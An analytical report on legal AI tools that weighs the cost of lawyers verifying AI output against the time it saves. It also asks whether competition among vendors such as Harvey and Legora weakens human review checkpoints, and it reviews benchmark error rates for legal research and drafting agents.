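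Law firm clients gain from a skipped review only if the firm passes on the saving, and they can rarely tell from a finished document how carefully anyone read it. If an error surfaces, they may recover some money. *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (Yuvaraj, 2025) gives the example of Deloitte, which partially refunded the Australian government for a report containing mistakes that AI had allegedly made. A refund of part of the fee may be far less than a client loses by acting on bad advice.

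### Opponents and courts

The other side may gain or lose from a missed error, depending on the work. In the NDA example, the customer drafted the sales ban and benefits if the software company's review misses it. In litigation, an invented case wastes the other side's time, because someone has to look for it before answering the argument that relies on it.

Opposing counsel cannot count on recovering what fabricated citations cost them. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) discusses *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 case in which the California Court of Appeal refused to award sanctions payable to opposing counsel. Counsel had not alerted the court to the fabricated citations, and seemed to have learned of them only when the court raised the problem. The ruling gives lawyers a reason to check their opponents' citations as well as their own, so a firm that skips a $50 review may cause another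 firm to spend much more.

Courts don't benefit from the time a lawyer saves by skipping review, but they have extra work when she files something with errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) lists checking citations, holding hearings and deciding on sanctions as work added to an already overburdened system. It cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026, which includes only cases where someone noticed the problem. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) warns that the burden could grow even if models improve, because cheaper drafting is likely to mean more filings. If the share of bad filings halves while the number of filings triples, courts receive 50% more bad filings.

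Sanctions shift part of this loss back to the lawyer who caused it. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs before filing because failing to check costs more than checking. The tracker shows that not all lawyers do, but the paper's account of their incentives is persuasive for filings. It doesn't apply to the NDA, because no judge reads it and no opponent has a reason to point out what the company's lawyers missed. The law firm with the fixed fee can therefore drop that review with little fear of sanctions.

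### Does checking use up the time that AI saves?

Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that an AI tool may not be worth having if a lawyer checks everything properly. Checking is necessary because AI models have no built-in connection to the facts, and users cannot see how they reach an answer. Lawyers also owe strict duties of honesty and must not mislead a court. Yuvaraj defines the net value of AI in legal practice as the gain in efficiency minus the cost of verification. He expects verification to increase with efficiency, often leaving negligible net value.

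Yuvaraj is a senior lecturer at the University of Auckland. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* names him, but Xira's repost (2025) mistakenly credits his paper to Cornell University, probably because Cornell hosts arXiv, the online archive where he posted it.

Yuvaraj calls the claim a hypothesis and does not base it on measured times. Columnists at Above the Law give an example in which an AI does ten hours' worth of research and returns 25 citations. Checking that each case exists and supports its point could take eight hours or more, which is at least 19 minutes per citation. If a lawyer needs only ten minutes per citation, she checks all 25 in just over four hours and still saves more than half of the ten hours. But if she also has to look for missing authorities, which means repeating much of the search, Yuvaraj is probably right.

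The argument is much weaker where checking takes much less time than doing the work. If a lawyer needs the renewal dates from 300 contracts and finding each by hand takes ten minutes, the task takes 50 hours. If the product links every date to its clause, she can check each one in a minute and finish in five hours. She may miss a later amendment that changed a date, but the tool still saves her 45 hours. The cost of a worthwhile check need not rise to match the time saved, because the break-even rule depends on e, d and L, not on how long the task takes by hand. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly describes verification as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. Stakes aren't the only factor, though, because a high-stakes fact can be very quick to check when it links to its source.

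Software could make some checks cheaper still. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes letting a language model suggest legal conclusions while a separate program tests them against rules written in a formal language, much as software checks a mathematical proof. This might suit a filing deadline or a tax threshold. Someone would still have to translate the law into those rules correctly, and a question such as whether a landlord acted reasonably does not translate well. For ordinary citations, *Is this Citation on Point?* suggests tools that separate easy citations from difficult ones, and warns that checking only whether a case exists may not be enough.

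Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique from a practitioner's point of view, objects that lawyers already verify everything, including junior associates' memos. It also argues that editing a mediocre draft is faster than starting from a blank page, and complains that Yuvaraj offers no time-and-motion data. The last complaint is fair, but the critique offers none either. The comparison with junior lawyers is only partly convincing, because a partner can usually assume that an associate read the cases, and can ask what else the associate considered. One reader replied that the burden of verification concerns what AI omits as much as what it includes.

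Vendors' figures mostly measure how fast the product works. Alexander (2026) of Thomson Reuters reports that CoCounsel completed each of 50 complex tasks in less than eight minutes, where a lawyer would need an estimated six hours on average. The eight minutes don't include a lawyer's time to check the result. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a drafting study that found a smaller gap on simpler work, where people took nearly 13 minutes per task and AI took seconds. Saving 13 minutes leaves little time for a careful review, so the paradox could hold on short tasks even though each check is quick.

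Salesforce's lawyers always check the work of AI agents, according to Huber, and a pilot found that negotiating NDAs with an agent was 25% quicker. Such figures are rare from departments that say they keep the review step. This one comes from the company itself, and it is unclear how much of the checking it includes. A 25% gain would be much smaller than the agent's speed would lead one to expect, but not negligible.

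Surveys show that lawyers change a lot of what AI gives them. Factor, a legal services company, surveyed more than 200 in-house and law firm leaders in 2026. Artificial Lawyer reports that 83% had broad access to AI tools, up from 61% in 2025, but only 22.1% had high trust in the output. It also reports that 69.7% of outputs still need "targeted edits or extensive rework", but the outlet added the words "of outputs" itself, so the figure might be a share of respondents. The figure also counts a corrected date the same as a rewritten contract, so it doesn't measure how much time the changes took.

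Morae's *Only 33% of Legal Professionals Trust the Results of AI-Assisted Legal Work* (2026), a survey of 850 senior legal professionals, comes closer to Yuvaraj's claim. Of those surveyed, 67% were concerned that the cost of human checking might outweigh the efficiency gains, and 48% reported that people always or often materially change the output before use. Morae's summary states the first finding more strongly, as a concern that the cost "is outweighing" the benefits. Both companies sell services to legal teams that struggle with AI, and neither survey timed anyone. The surveys are decent evidence that lawyers find checking burdensome, but poor evidence of whether it cancels out the time saved. Fewer than one in four of Morae's respondents felt equipped to evaluate what they might be missing.

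Factor also found that teams with high trust were three times as likely to report a positive return on their investment. Artificial Lawyer's interpretation is that accuracy leads to trust, which leads to more use and better returns. That may well be right, since people should trust a better product more. But a team that checks less because it trusts its product would also report a better return, since it counts the hours it saved and can't count the errors it no longer catches.

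## Does competition between vendors weaken or strengthen oversight?

A vendor whose product waits for a lawyer's approval may lose customers to a vendor whose product does not. The argument that competition wears checkpoints down has four premises:

- Buyers see how fast a product is, but not the errors that slip past a reviewer.
- Vendors bear little of the loss from those errors.
- Rivals copy each other's features within weeks.
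- A product that stops to ask looks worse in a demonstration than one that runs straight through.

If all four conditions hold, even a vendor that believes in careful review has a reason to cut it, because the extra checkpoints lose sales and the customer can't see the errors they prevent.

Competition could instead strengthen oversight. A law firm that leaks a client's secrets or cites an invented case in a filing publicly damages its reputation, so it should prefer a product it can trust and control. Vendors would then have to offer audit logs, access controls and output that is easy to check, or lose sales.

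The two arguments mostly concern different features. An audit log records what an agent did without taking any of the lawyer's time, while an approval stop interrupts her. Competition can therefore lead vendors to add logs and make stops optional in the same year, and the record of 2025 and 2026 looks more like this than a general decline in oversight.

### The agent race of 2025 and 2026

Harvey introduced agents on 11 March 2025. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey To Roll Out Agentic Workflows* (2025) quotes its definition at the time, which included the ability to "meaningfully interact with humans" during a task. That summer Harvey added a builder for custom workflows and a tool for longer research tasks.

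Legora raised $550 million at a valuation of $5.5 billion in late February 2026, and a few weeks later Harvey raised $200 million at $11 billion, according to Newcomer's *Harvey & Legora in a Land-Grab Race for Dominance of Legal AI*. Harvey's annualized revenue was more than $200 million, about twice Legora's, so investors valued Harvey at up to 55 times its annual revenue. Investors paying that much presumably expect a great deal of growth, which both companies expect to get from agents. In a funding statement on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Harvey promised to expand the agents its customers run and described agents that take workflows "from start to finish".

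Harvey had more than 500 ready-made agents by 5 May, according to its *Built by Lawyers, Tailored by You* (2026). Two days later, Artificial Lawyer's *Legora Launches aOS ‘Agentic Operating System’* (2026) reported that Legora had a system to carry out complex work from the first request to delivery to the client. At the launch event, Legora's chief executive, Max Junestrand, said that "Legal AI is dead" and that the age of "agentic law" had begun, according to Legal IT Insider's *Legal AI is dead. Long live Legal AI?* In July, a banner on Harvey's website also promised agents that "execute legal work end-to-end".

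On 15 July Harvey made long-running tasks generally available. Lawyers used to have to stay with the assistant and direct it step by step through a complex request. They can now hand over the task, leave, and receive an email when it is finished, according to Harvey's *Thread Experience Update* (2026). Harvey and Legora released their Intake products in October. By then Harvey had raised another $550 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, according to LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026). Legora raised the same amount on 21 October at a valuation of $8.8 billion, according to Move the Needle's *Legora raises $550m to put AI agents to work in law firms* (2026).

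Thomson Reuters, a much older company, now uses similar language. Its *Legal AI in 2026* claims that CoCounsel manages complex workflows autonomously, and that its output meets professional standards "without constant human correction". It also lists, among the drawbacks of general-purpose models, that a person must direct each step and verify the outputs by hand. A more accurate product does need less correction, so the comparison isn't unreasonable. But it treats a lawyer's checking as a defect of the rival product, and Thomson Reuters presumably expects buyers to agree.

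### Buyers measure use, and seldom errors

Suppose a legal department tries a product on 50 NDAs. Dropping a ten-minute review of each one saves more than eight hours, which everyone notices. At the 3% error rate and 70% detection rate used earlier, dropping the reviews also lets through about one more faulty contract, which nobody will find unless someone rereads all 50.

Large law firms test products for much longer than that, but what they measure has a similar gap. *Director of Innovation at large law firm on why firms adopt Harvey* is Asplund's interview with an anonymous director who selects AI tools for such a firm. Asplund asked which criteria matter most and suggested output quality among others, but the director named the vendor's help with training and then cost. Strict security rules had already eliminated many products. The firm does run a small pilot, survey the users and take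 their complaints to the vendor, so errors that users notice do count.

After the purchase, the director counts conversations and completed projects. If the heaviest user has had 100 conversations, the director wants others to have had 50 to 75 and asks anyone with fewer to explain why. A lawyer who runs fewer tasks because she checks each one thoroughly would have to explain herself too. Harvey supplies numbers for this kind of management. In March 2026 it announced a redesigned dashboard that would help customers understand engagement, show a return on investment and "proactively drive adoption".

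The interview is one person's account of one firm, and other firms may well test accuracy more formally. It is still better evidence than a vendor's description of its customers, and it supports the premise that buyers see how fast a tool is and how much it is used more clearly than they see missed errors.

Under the contracts described earlier, vendors bear little of the loss from an error, but they can still lose the customer. The director seldom signs for longer than a year and prefers six months, so a customer who notices a bad error before the renewal date can leave soon afterward, whatever the vendor's liability cap. The customer will probably learn of an invented case in a court filing by then, but probably not of the sales ban left in the NDA.

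### Do rivals copy each other?

The director believes that if Harvey or Legora pulls ahead on some capability, "by the next day, they'll both have the same thing". LawFuel reports that the two have long faced accusations of copying each other. Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, told Newcomer that Legora, as the second mover, benefits from appearing in the same press coverage as the bigger company. When asked whether clients were comparing the two, he said they were also considering "like 30 others".

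The dates give less support to the idea of quick copying. In *Introducing Agent Builder* (9 March 2026), Harvey already planned agents for longer tasks and agents that run on a schedule in the background. The scheduled agents reached early access on 17 June, according to Harvey's *Scheduling Custom Agents*, and the agents for longer tasks became generally available in July. Both releases came after Legora's launch in May, but Harvey had planned them before it. Junestrand said Legora had been building towards its system for three years.

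The Intake launches are also weak evidence of copying, because such a product takes more than a day to build. Legal Cheek found it unclear whether either company knew of the other's plans. They may have listened to the same customers. Both companies also build on models from the same AI laboratories, so when a new model can work reliably for longer, both can offer longer-running agents at about the same time.

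Legora's behaviour since October is a small test of whether one vendor's looser design spreads to its rival. Harvey's Intake brings in a lawyer only when review is needed. About a month after Harvey announced it, Realtid reported that Legora's agent still asked for approval before sending or booking anything. A month is short, but it should have been enough for Legora to follow if rivals match each other within weeks.

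Competition could weaken oversight even if vendors are slow to copy each other, because a vendor that expects its rivals to drop an oversight step next year has a reason to drop it now, whether or not they do.

### Questions that buyers like

A product that pauses for human input may look slow in a demonstration, and vendors seem to think that buyers want few interruptions. Harvey's *Delegate the Work. Own the Judgment* advertises "Nudges Only When It Matters". Thomson Reuters says that eight-stage workflows on a general model need continuous monitoring, and presents this as a drawback.

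The director's experience partly contradicts this. For drafting, the firm moved towards tools for particular practice areas because they "ask the right follow-up questions", which a large general product often did not. Large firms also don't buy on the strength of a demonstration. The director said vendors expect to be live the day after showing the product, when six to eight months is normal.

Buyers can value an agent's questions before drafting for their convenience alone. Asking which side the client is on, for example, improves the draft and saves the lawyer time on corrections. If the agent instead asks her after drafting to confirm that she has read the untouched clauses of an NDA, she loses ten minutes and the draft stays the same. Buyers will pay for that kind of approval step only if they care about errors they may never see.

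Demonstrations probably matter more to in-house departments. The director, who works for a law firm and knows this second-hand, said these departments buy on a smaller scale, watch their budgets and set less stringent security requirements. If this is right, the buyers with the simplest selection process are also the ones buying Intake products, where a lawyer may see only a fraction of the requests.

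### What trust sells

The argument that oversight wins sales has good support on confidentiality. In the Harvard Center on the Legal Profession's *Harvey's strategic evolution*, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins describe how Harvey, after its early work inside law firms, invested in isolated computing environments, administrator controls and the separation of client matters. They call governance "a competitive lever" because it gets a product into firms. Their evidence includes a remark by Marc Andrusko of a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in Harvey, that "nobody gets fired for buying Harvey". Roberts and Wilkins say that neither of them has tried the product and that almost nobody outside the firms that have adopted it has used it, so outsiders can't easily compare how it handles review.

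As a buyer, the director rules out any product that trains on the firm's data or lets data leave the firm's private environment. Vendors have responded to such demands. Legora offers role-based access and audit trails that cover every tool call, file access and agent action. Harvey began letting administrators search and export audit logs from their control panel on 15 October 2026, the week of the Intake launches.

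These features are useful, but they don't require anyone to read the work. Vendors can easily compete on them because adding them doesn't slow the product.

Other additions make review faster, but it is harder to tell whether they improve it. According to Harvey's *Release Notes* (2026), since 10 November a lawyer can select several cells in a review table, which holds facts extracted from many documents, and mark them all as verified at once. Since 12 November she can apply all of Harvey's suggested edits in Word at once, or go through them one by one. Marking 40 renewal dates together saves clicking if she has already checked them against their contracts. If she hasn't, a partner who relies on the table can't tell that the dates marked as verified were never checked. On 25 November Harvey added a preview that runs a new question on the first ten rows before the whole table. That probably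 does improve review, since a lawyer who sees that Harvey misread the question in ten contracts can fix it before it affects 1,000.

Clients also influence what firms buy. Some of the director's clients want their work done manually even after the firm explains its security. Others insist on particular tools and ask for Harvey by name, which the director attributes to news coverage, partnerships and sponsorship. Such a request moves the product to the front of the queue, but it still goes through the firm's usual security and procurement reviews.

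LawFuel reports that Harvey signed Gabriel Macht, who played the lawyer Harvey Specter in *Suits*, and that Legora hired Jude Law. Unprompted visits to Legora's website rose by 900% in the month after the advertisements ran, according to a Financial Times figure that LawFuel cites. Trust in a familiar name somewhat helps a vendor's sales, but it gives the vendor no reason to improve its checkpoints.

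### AI laboratories enter the market

Harvey and Legora also face competition from companies that supply them. Roberts and Wilkins noted that by April 2026 the developers of general AI models had begun to move into particular professions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched a legal plugin for its general assistant. The plugin automates document review, risk flagging, NDA sorting and compliance checks, according to Sacra's analyst page *Anthropic legal plugin pressures Harvey*.

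Microsoft released a Legal Agent in Word in April, after the technical team of Robin AI, a British legal AI company, joined Microsoft. On 15 October it launched Copilot for Legal, which has more than 20 legal functions and includes Harvey and Legora as partners. Legal technology journalist Robert Ambrogi, cited by Realtid, counts Microsoft as the fourth big AI company in five months to expand its own legal offering. LexisNexis, Westlaw's main rival, is also both a partner and a competitor of Harvey, whose users pull legal research through it.

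Sacra's analysis gives one reason this competition could strengthen oversight. Harvey dropped its own legal model after general models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI beat it on BigLaw Bench, Harvey's test of legal tasks. Sacra argues that if every vendor can get equally good legal reasoning from general models, Harvey's only defensible advantage is what surrounds the model, such as review steps, a firm's own playbooks, security controls and approvals. Specialist vendors would then have to compete on careful process, because they would have little else that AI labs can't offer.

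That forecast fits large firms better than small legal departments. A department that wants its routine NDAs sorted cheaply may find a general assistant good enough. A specialist vendor could respond by offering better review or by trying to match the assistant's speed and price. Roberts and Wilkins, who take Harvey's strategy seriously, say they don't know whether specialist products can hold their position.

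Competition between AI laboratories also makes reviewers' work harder. Between 13 and 23 November 2026, Harvey added five new models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to its product. Users can choose a model or let Harvey choose. Each new model may well be better on average, but it may also make different mistakes. An associate who learned over the summer to check for missed amendments may be looking for an error that the newer models no longer tend to make.

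### Harvey's advice and Harvey's advertising

In *Why Attorney Oversight Makes Legal AI More Powerful*, Harvey warns buyers that fewer checkpoints are "often a risk signal, not a benefit". If a vendor advertises less oversight, Harvey calls that a red flag and asks what the vendor has reduced and whether it is shifting risk to the customer. It recommends that lawyers treat every output as provisional until they have confirmed its sources, reasoning and fitness for purpose.

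Harvey also promotes its agents as doing legal work end to end. When it introduced its library of 500 agents, it promised to take lawyers "from intake to client-ready deliverables in a single click" (reposted in Legal Support Network's *Automating law*). In July, Harvey invited customers in *The Brief* (2026) to hand off complex work and "step away with confidence".

Much of this can be reconciled. Harvey recommends the right level of review for each task rather than a stop at every step, and warns against slowing every workflow to a crawl. An agent could work without interruption and return a draft with a source for every claim, which a lawyer could then check thoroughly. "End to end" would describe the agent's part of the job. This is consistent with Harvey's agent page, where the company promises "review-ready" output and says every step is logged so that the customer can check the work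 before sharing it.

The single-click claim is harder to defend. A deliverable that still needs a lawyer's check is not ready for the client, and a single click does not include that check. The claim makes sense only as an exaggeration, and it advertises what Harvey tells buyers to distrust.

Default settings matter more than slogans. Harvey writes in its oversight post that careful use should be the default. According to *Long Horizon Agents*, a Harvey help page from the early-access period, when a lawyer gives the agent a complex task and no other instructions, it makes a plan and carries it out. To see the plan first, she has to ask for it or type a command. If the agent meets an ambiguity, it pauses to ask a question, which she can skip to let the agent use its own judgement.

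Further down the same page, Harvey explains how users can trust the outputs by saying "you approve the plan before work starts". That is true only for users who asked to see the plan. By default, the lawyer in the NDA example would not see it, so she would lose her chance to widen the review.

Harvey kept the feature off in early access until an administrator requested it, and it advises users to read the plan because correcting it is faster than fixing the output. A customer that wants plan approval can tell its lawyers to ask for it every time. But busy people often leave defaults alone, and Harvey chose the default with fewer checkpoints.

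Harvey's co-founder Gabe Pereyra expects the bottleneck in legal work to move towards review, prioritisation and coordination, much as it has in Harvey's own engineering. *Legal is Next* (Pereyra, 2026) describes an internal system, Spectre, that handles a growing share of that engineering work. Incidents, bug reports and messages now trigger much of the work without a human prompt, and the engineers produce more than they can easily review. Pereyra also writes that clients have seen agents negotiate contracts "with meaningful autonomy". If he is right, lawyers will have more output to review in the same number of hours, so a vendor that helps them review well would have something valuable to sell. A vendor that helps them review less would also save them time, and could probably demonstrate that saving sooner.

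### What would show that competition is the cause

No published study appears to have measured whether competition between legal AI vendors changes the human checkpoints in their products. Both the claim that it weakens oversight and the claim that it strengthens it rest on arguments about incentives and on vendors' statements.

Coding software is the closest comparable market, because agents arrived there earlier. Sacra observes that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, put the company in direct competition with start-ups that had built coding tools on its models. Google's coding agent, Jules, shows one way an automated check can replace a human one. When no person has to approve a plan, a second AI agent, which Google added in January 2026, criticises it before Jules writes any code. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports 9.5% fewer task failures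 as a result. If that is a relative reduction, about nine in ten failures remain.

Google's figure measures the effect of the critic. It doesn't show why some plans needed no human approval in the first place, and a rival's product is only one possible reason. The result may not carry over to law either. As Pereyra points out, other machines can test code, and an agent often discovers that its program is faulty by running it. It gets no such signal when it leaves a sales ban in a contract.

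Researchers could run a first test in law using release notes and old copies of help pages. For each product and month, they could record whether each checkpoint was compulsory, on by default, optional or absent, and then see whether checkpoints became weaker after a rival's launch. According to the published record, Harvey's plan review was optional in early access in June and in the general release in July. It was still optional on the agent page in November, after Legora and Microsoft had both launched competing products in October. This record covers only one checkpoint at one company over five months, and the checkpoint had little room to weaken because it was never compulsory.

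If a vendor loosened its oversight defaults after a rival's launch, competition might not be the cause. Better models can justify fewer stops for human review, and they reach all the vendors at about the same time. A study would have to compare what vendors do after a rival's launch with what they do after a better model arrives. If they loosen their defaults after launches but not after better models, competition is the likelier cause.

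Vendors already have more direct evidence. Their sales teams often record why they lost a customer, and those records would show how often buyers complained about too many approvals or too few. A vendor could also run an experiment, turning on plan approval for a random half of its new customers and comparing the two groups' use, renewals and errors found in a later audit. If customers with plan approval renewed just as often, the vendor could keep it without losing business.

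The tender documents that firms send to competing vendors would show whether buyers ask about missed errors. Harvey's oversight post suggests ten questions for buyers, including ones on visible sources, the use of client data for training, integration with existing systems and the tracking of "potential risk areas". None covers how many errors get past a reviewer or where the product stops by default. If real tenders also omit these two questions, good answers to them are unlikely to win a vendor a sale.

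## How often are legal AI products wrong, and which errors can a reviewer see?

Independent testers have measured error rates for only a few legal AI products and for some of the models that vendors build them on. The rates range from 17% to more than 85%. Some of that spread reflects differences in product quality, but much of it comes from what each test counts as one output, which may be a short answer to a research question or a whole memo.

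### The Stanford study of 2024

The best-known figure, that commercial legal research tools hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time, comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study mainly by Stanford University researchers. They registered their 202 questions about US law before the tests, so they could not pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular court or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

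In spring 2024 they put these questions to Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and to two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They also tested GPT-4, a general-purpose model, without a legal database for comparison. No lawyers answered the questions, so the study has no human baseline.

Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate and 17% hallucinated. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers contain more statements that can be wrong. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but only because it gave an incomplete answer, or none, to 62% of the questions. Nearly half of its complete answers were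 hallucinated.

The vendors' disagreement with this result is largely about what counts as a hallucination. A Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", apparently meaning invented cases. LexisNexis, which released a second version of its tool after the tests, said it promised "not perfection" but that its linked citations would be free of hallucination. Both claims may be roughly true if only invented cases count. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also meet that standard, whether or not the case was relevant.

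Thomson Reuters had a weaker case on access because it had refused the researchers three times. It let them test AI-Assisted Research after they published their first results, and that tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

The better objections concern the questions and the date. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions and say their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. They also tested products from early 2024, and the Westlaw tool appears to have run on GPT-4. Williams was still citing the figures in 2026 for what commercial tools "still produce", but they are too old to serve as the error rate of a product on sale now.

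### Research answers in 2025

*VLAIR* (2025) is a larger comparison by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. In July 2025, the company tested three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT on 200 US legal research questions contributed by large law firms. As a baseline, lawyers from one US firm answered the same questions and could use any tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%.

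The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the specialist products scored 78% to 81% and ChatGPT scored 80%, while the lawyers scored 71% according to a press release from Alexi. The specialist products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on sources.

Graders could give partial marks, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that one answer in five was wrong. An answer could lose marks for leaving out a point in the reference answer. Vals AI believes the lawyers lost marks this way because they wrote shorter answers. The lawyers also received fewer zeros than the AI products, so their lower average may be partly due to brevity, which is a less serious fault in a colleague than a confident wrong answer.

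Vals AI reports that the AI products beat the lawyers by an average of 31 points on 150 questions, and that the lawyers won by an average of nine points where they did better. Those margins would put AI about 21 points ahead overall, but the actual gap is between five and nine points. The margins may be based on only the best AI answer to each question.

The most widely used products are missing from Vals AI's legal research results. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. A vendor might withdraw for several reasons, but a bad score is the obvious one, so the published scores probably overstate how well the market performs. Vals AI also has a customer relationship with at least one of the companies it tested. According to LawSites'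 *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), an earlier Vals AI report did cover Harvey and CoCounsel, but on tasks such as summarising documents and marking up contracts. That report therefore can't be used to judge how much the research tools in the Stanford study have improved.

The lawyers and every product except ChatGPT did worse on questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, by 14 points on average. There were only 14 such questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but its direction agrees with the Stanford study, where hallucination rates were slightly higher on questions specific to a court or a date. Each product had a different problem with the one question that asked for a survey of all 50 states. Counsel Stack timed out, Alexi summarised an incomplete secondary source, and ChatGPT, like the lawyers, answered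 correctly but with thin sources.

Rayan Krishnan of Vals AI said that even if the tools are 70% accurate, "that remaining 30% is really valuable to have human input for", according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*. He is right, but the wrong answers are not labelled, so a lawyer who wants to improve the 30% has to check every answer.

### Whole tasks in 2026

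Scores are far lower when an agent has to produce a whole piece of work. In May 2026 Harvey, a legal AI vendor, released its own Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which others can run. Its tasks span 24 practice areas. In each, an agent receives materials and produces a piece of work, such as a memo on a deal. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a sample task with 57 criteria, covering nine legal issues that Harvey planted in the materials. The work passes only if it meets every criterion. Harvey argues that a memo catching eight out of ten material risks is not 80% useful, because one missed risk could sink the deal. It wants firms to use the results to decide which work they can delegate and which should stay "heavily human-in-the-loop".

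Harvey's *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) scored leading models by this standard. The models completed fewer than 10% of the tasks, according to *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026). Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, then ran its own version of the benchmark. Claude Fable 5 came first, passing 14.2% of tasks, and the next two models tied at 7.5%.

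These results are for models in a plain setup, not for any vendor's finished product. Vals AI, which also runs the benchmark, says the agent has six basic tools for reading, searching and editing files and running commands, plus skills for handling Word, PowerPoint and Excel documents. A product with a firm's playbooks and a legal database might do better. Harvey sells that kind of product, so it has some commercial interest in a test that bare models fail, but Vals AI's independent run makes it unlikely that Harvey exaggerated the failures.

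The ranking also compares models with one another, not with lawyers. An associate who had to meet all 57 criteria in one attempt might fail most of the time too. The scores date quickly, as Artificial Analysis has since moved to a revised version of the test, and its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Vals AI warns that its results can't be compared with Artificial Analysis's.

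### What counts as one output

Suppose the NDA that the sales employee forwarded has 30 clauses. The agent corrects the secrecy period and the governing law, correctly leaves 27 clauses unchanged, and misses the sales ban. It has handled 29 of the 30 clauses correctly, or 97%, but found only two of the three problems. It would fail on a benchmark like Harvey's, which scores each contract as a whole. All three results are accurate, and a vendor can choose which one to advertise.

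The gap between them widens as documents get longer. If each of 40 independent claims in a memo is 99% reliable, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 67%. About one memo in three therefore contains an error. The same calculation for other lengths and rates gives the share of memos with at least one error:

| Reliability of each claim | 10 claims | 40 claims | 100 claims |
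|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 99% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| 97% | 26% | 70% | 95% |

If 99% of claims are correct, a hundred memos of 40 claims each will contain about 40 errors. If the errors are independent, they will fall in about 33 memos, about six of which will contain more than one, so a reviewer who stops at the first mistake will sometimes miss another. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors will still let about one memo in nine go out with a mistake. Real errors probably cluster, because one misunderstanding of the facts can spoil several claims. The same 40 errors would then fall in fewer memos, with more errors in each on average.

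By the same calculation, an agent that passes 14.2% of tasks with 57 criteria each would have to meet about 97% of the criteria if its failures were independent, and somewhat fewer if they clustered. A lawyer could find nearly every point in such an agent's work sound, even though the work would fail about six times out of seven. The formula for residual error uses the error rate for whole outputs, so entering a vendor's error rate for single claims would make the product look far safer than it is.

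An accuracy figure also goes out of date when the model changes, and the newer model is not always better. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, researchers gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models that ChatGPT had offered to free users between late 2023 and late 2025, then looked up the more than 8,000 case citations in the responses. About 25% of the citations from the early models were false, meaning that the case did not exist or the reference belonged to a different case. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best model of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. In a document with ten citations, this increase raises the chance of at least one false citation from 12% to 49%, if the errors are independent. These were general models without a legal database, so the rates do not apply to a product like CoCounsel, but a legal product built on such models may also get worse in some respects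 when its vendor adopts a new one.

Accuracy also varies with the task. In the Vals AI test, the lawyers beat the AI products on four of the ten types of question. Williams gives the example of a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and then has it draft arguments from a large set of long ones. Her good experience with the summaries is very weak evidence of how well the tool will do the new task. Alexander, a tester at the vendor Thomson Reuters, similarly says that benchmarks mean little if their tasks don't capture how legal work unfolds.

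### Errors in order of visibility

Williams divides the risk of failure into how often a tool fails, how much harm the failure does, and how likely someone is to catch it in time. Tests of legal AI mostly measure how often tools fail. For a reviewer, the chance of catching an error matters at least as much, and it varies greatly by type of error.

A missing answer is the easiest failure to see. In the Vals AI test, Midpage and ChatGPT each reported eight times that they could not find the right documents. This slows the lawyer down but doesn't mislead her.

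A reviewer can spot an invented citation nearly as easily if she looks it up. The error is slightly harder to see when the reference is real but belongs to another case. One of the ChatGPT models cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the case that begins on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A lawyer who checks only that a case exists at that reference will miss the error.

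Invented citations are clearly rarer than in 2023, although the latest ChatGPT figures show the decline has not been steady. Research products that link each citation to a database have an extra safeguard, because a link to an invented case won't open. Lawyers still cite invented cases in filings, mostly because nobody looked them up.

Catching a wrong quotation takes a little more work, since the reviewer has to open the case and search for the words. Software can do much of this. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, the researchers planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI agents look for them. The agent built on GPT-5 found 95.2% of the quotations in which the researchers had swapped a word or two for synonyms. It found only 52.8% of the wrong page references, but this is a poor guide to what a lawyer would find, because page numbers for many cases are available only through Westlaw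 and LexisNexis. The agent was limited to free sources and could not check them, but a lawyer with a subscription can do so quickly.

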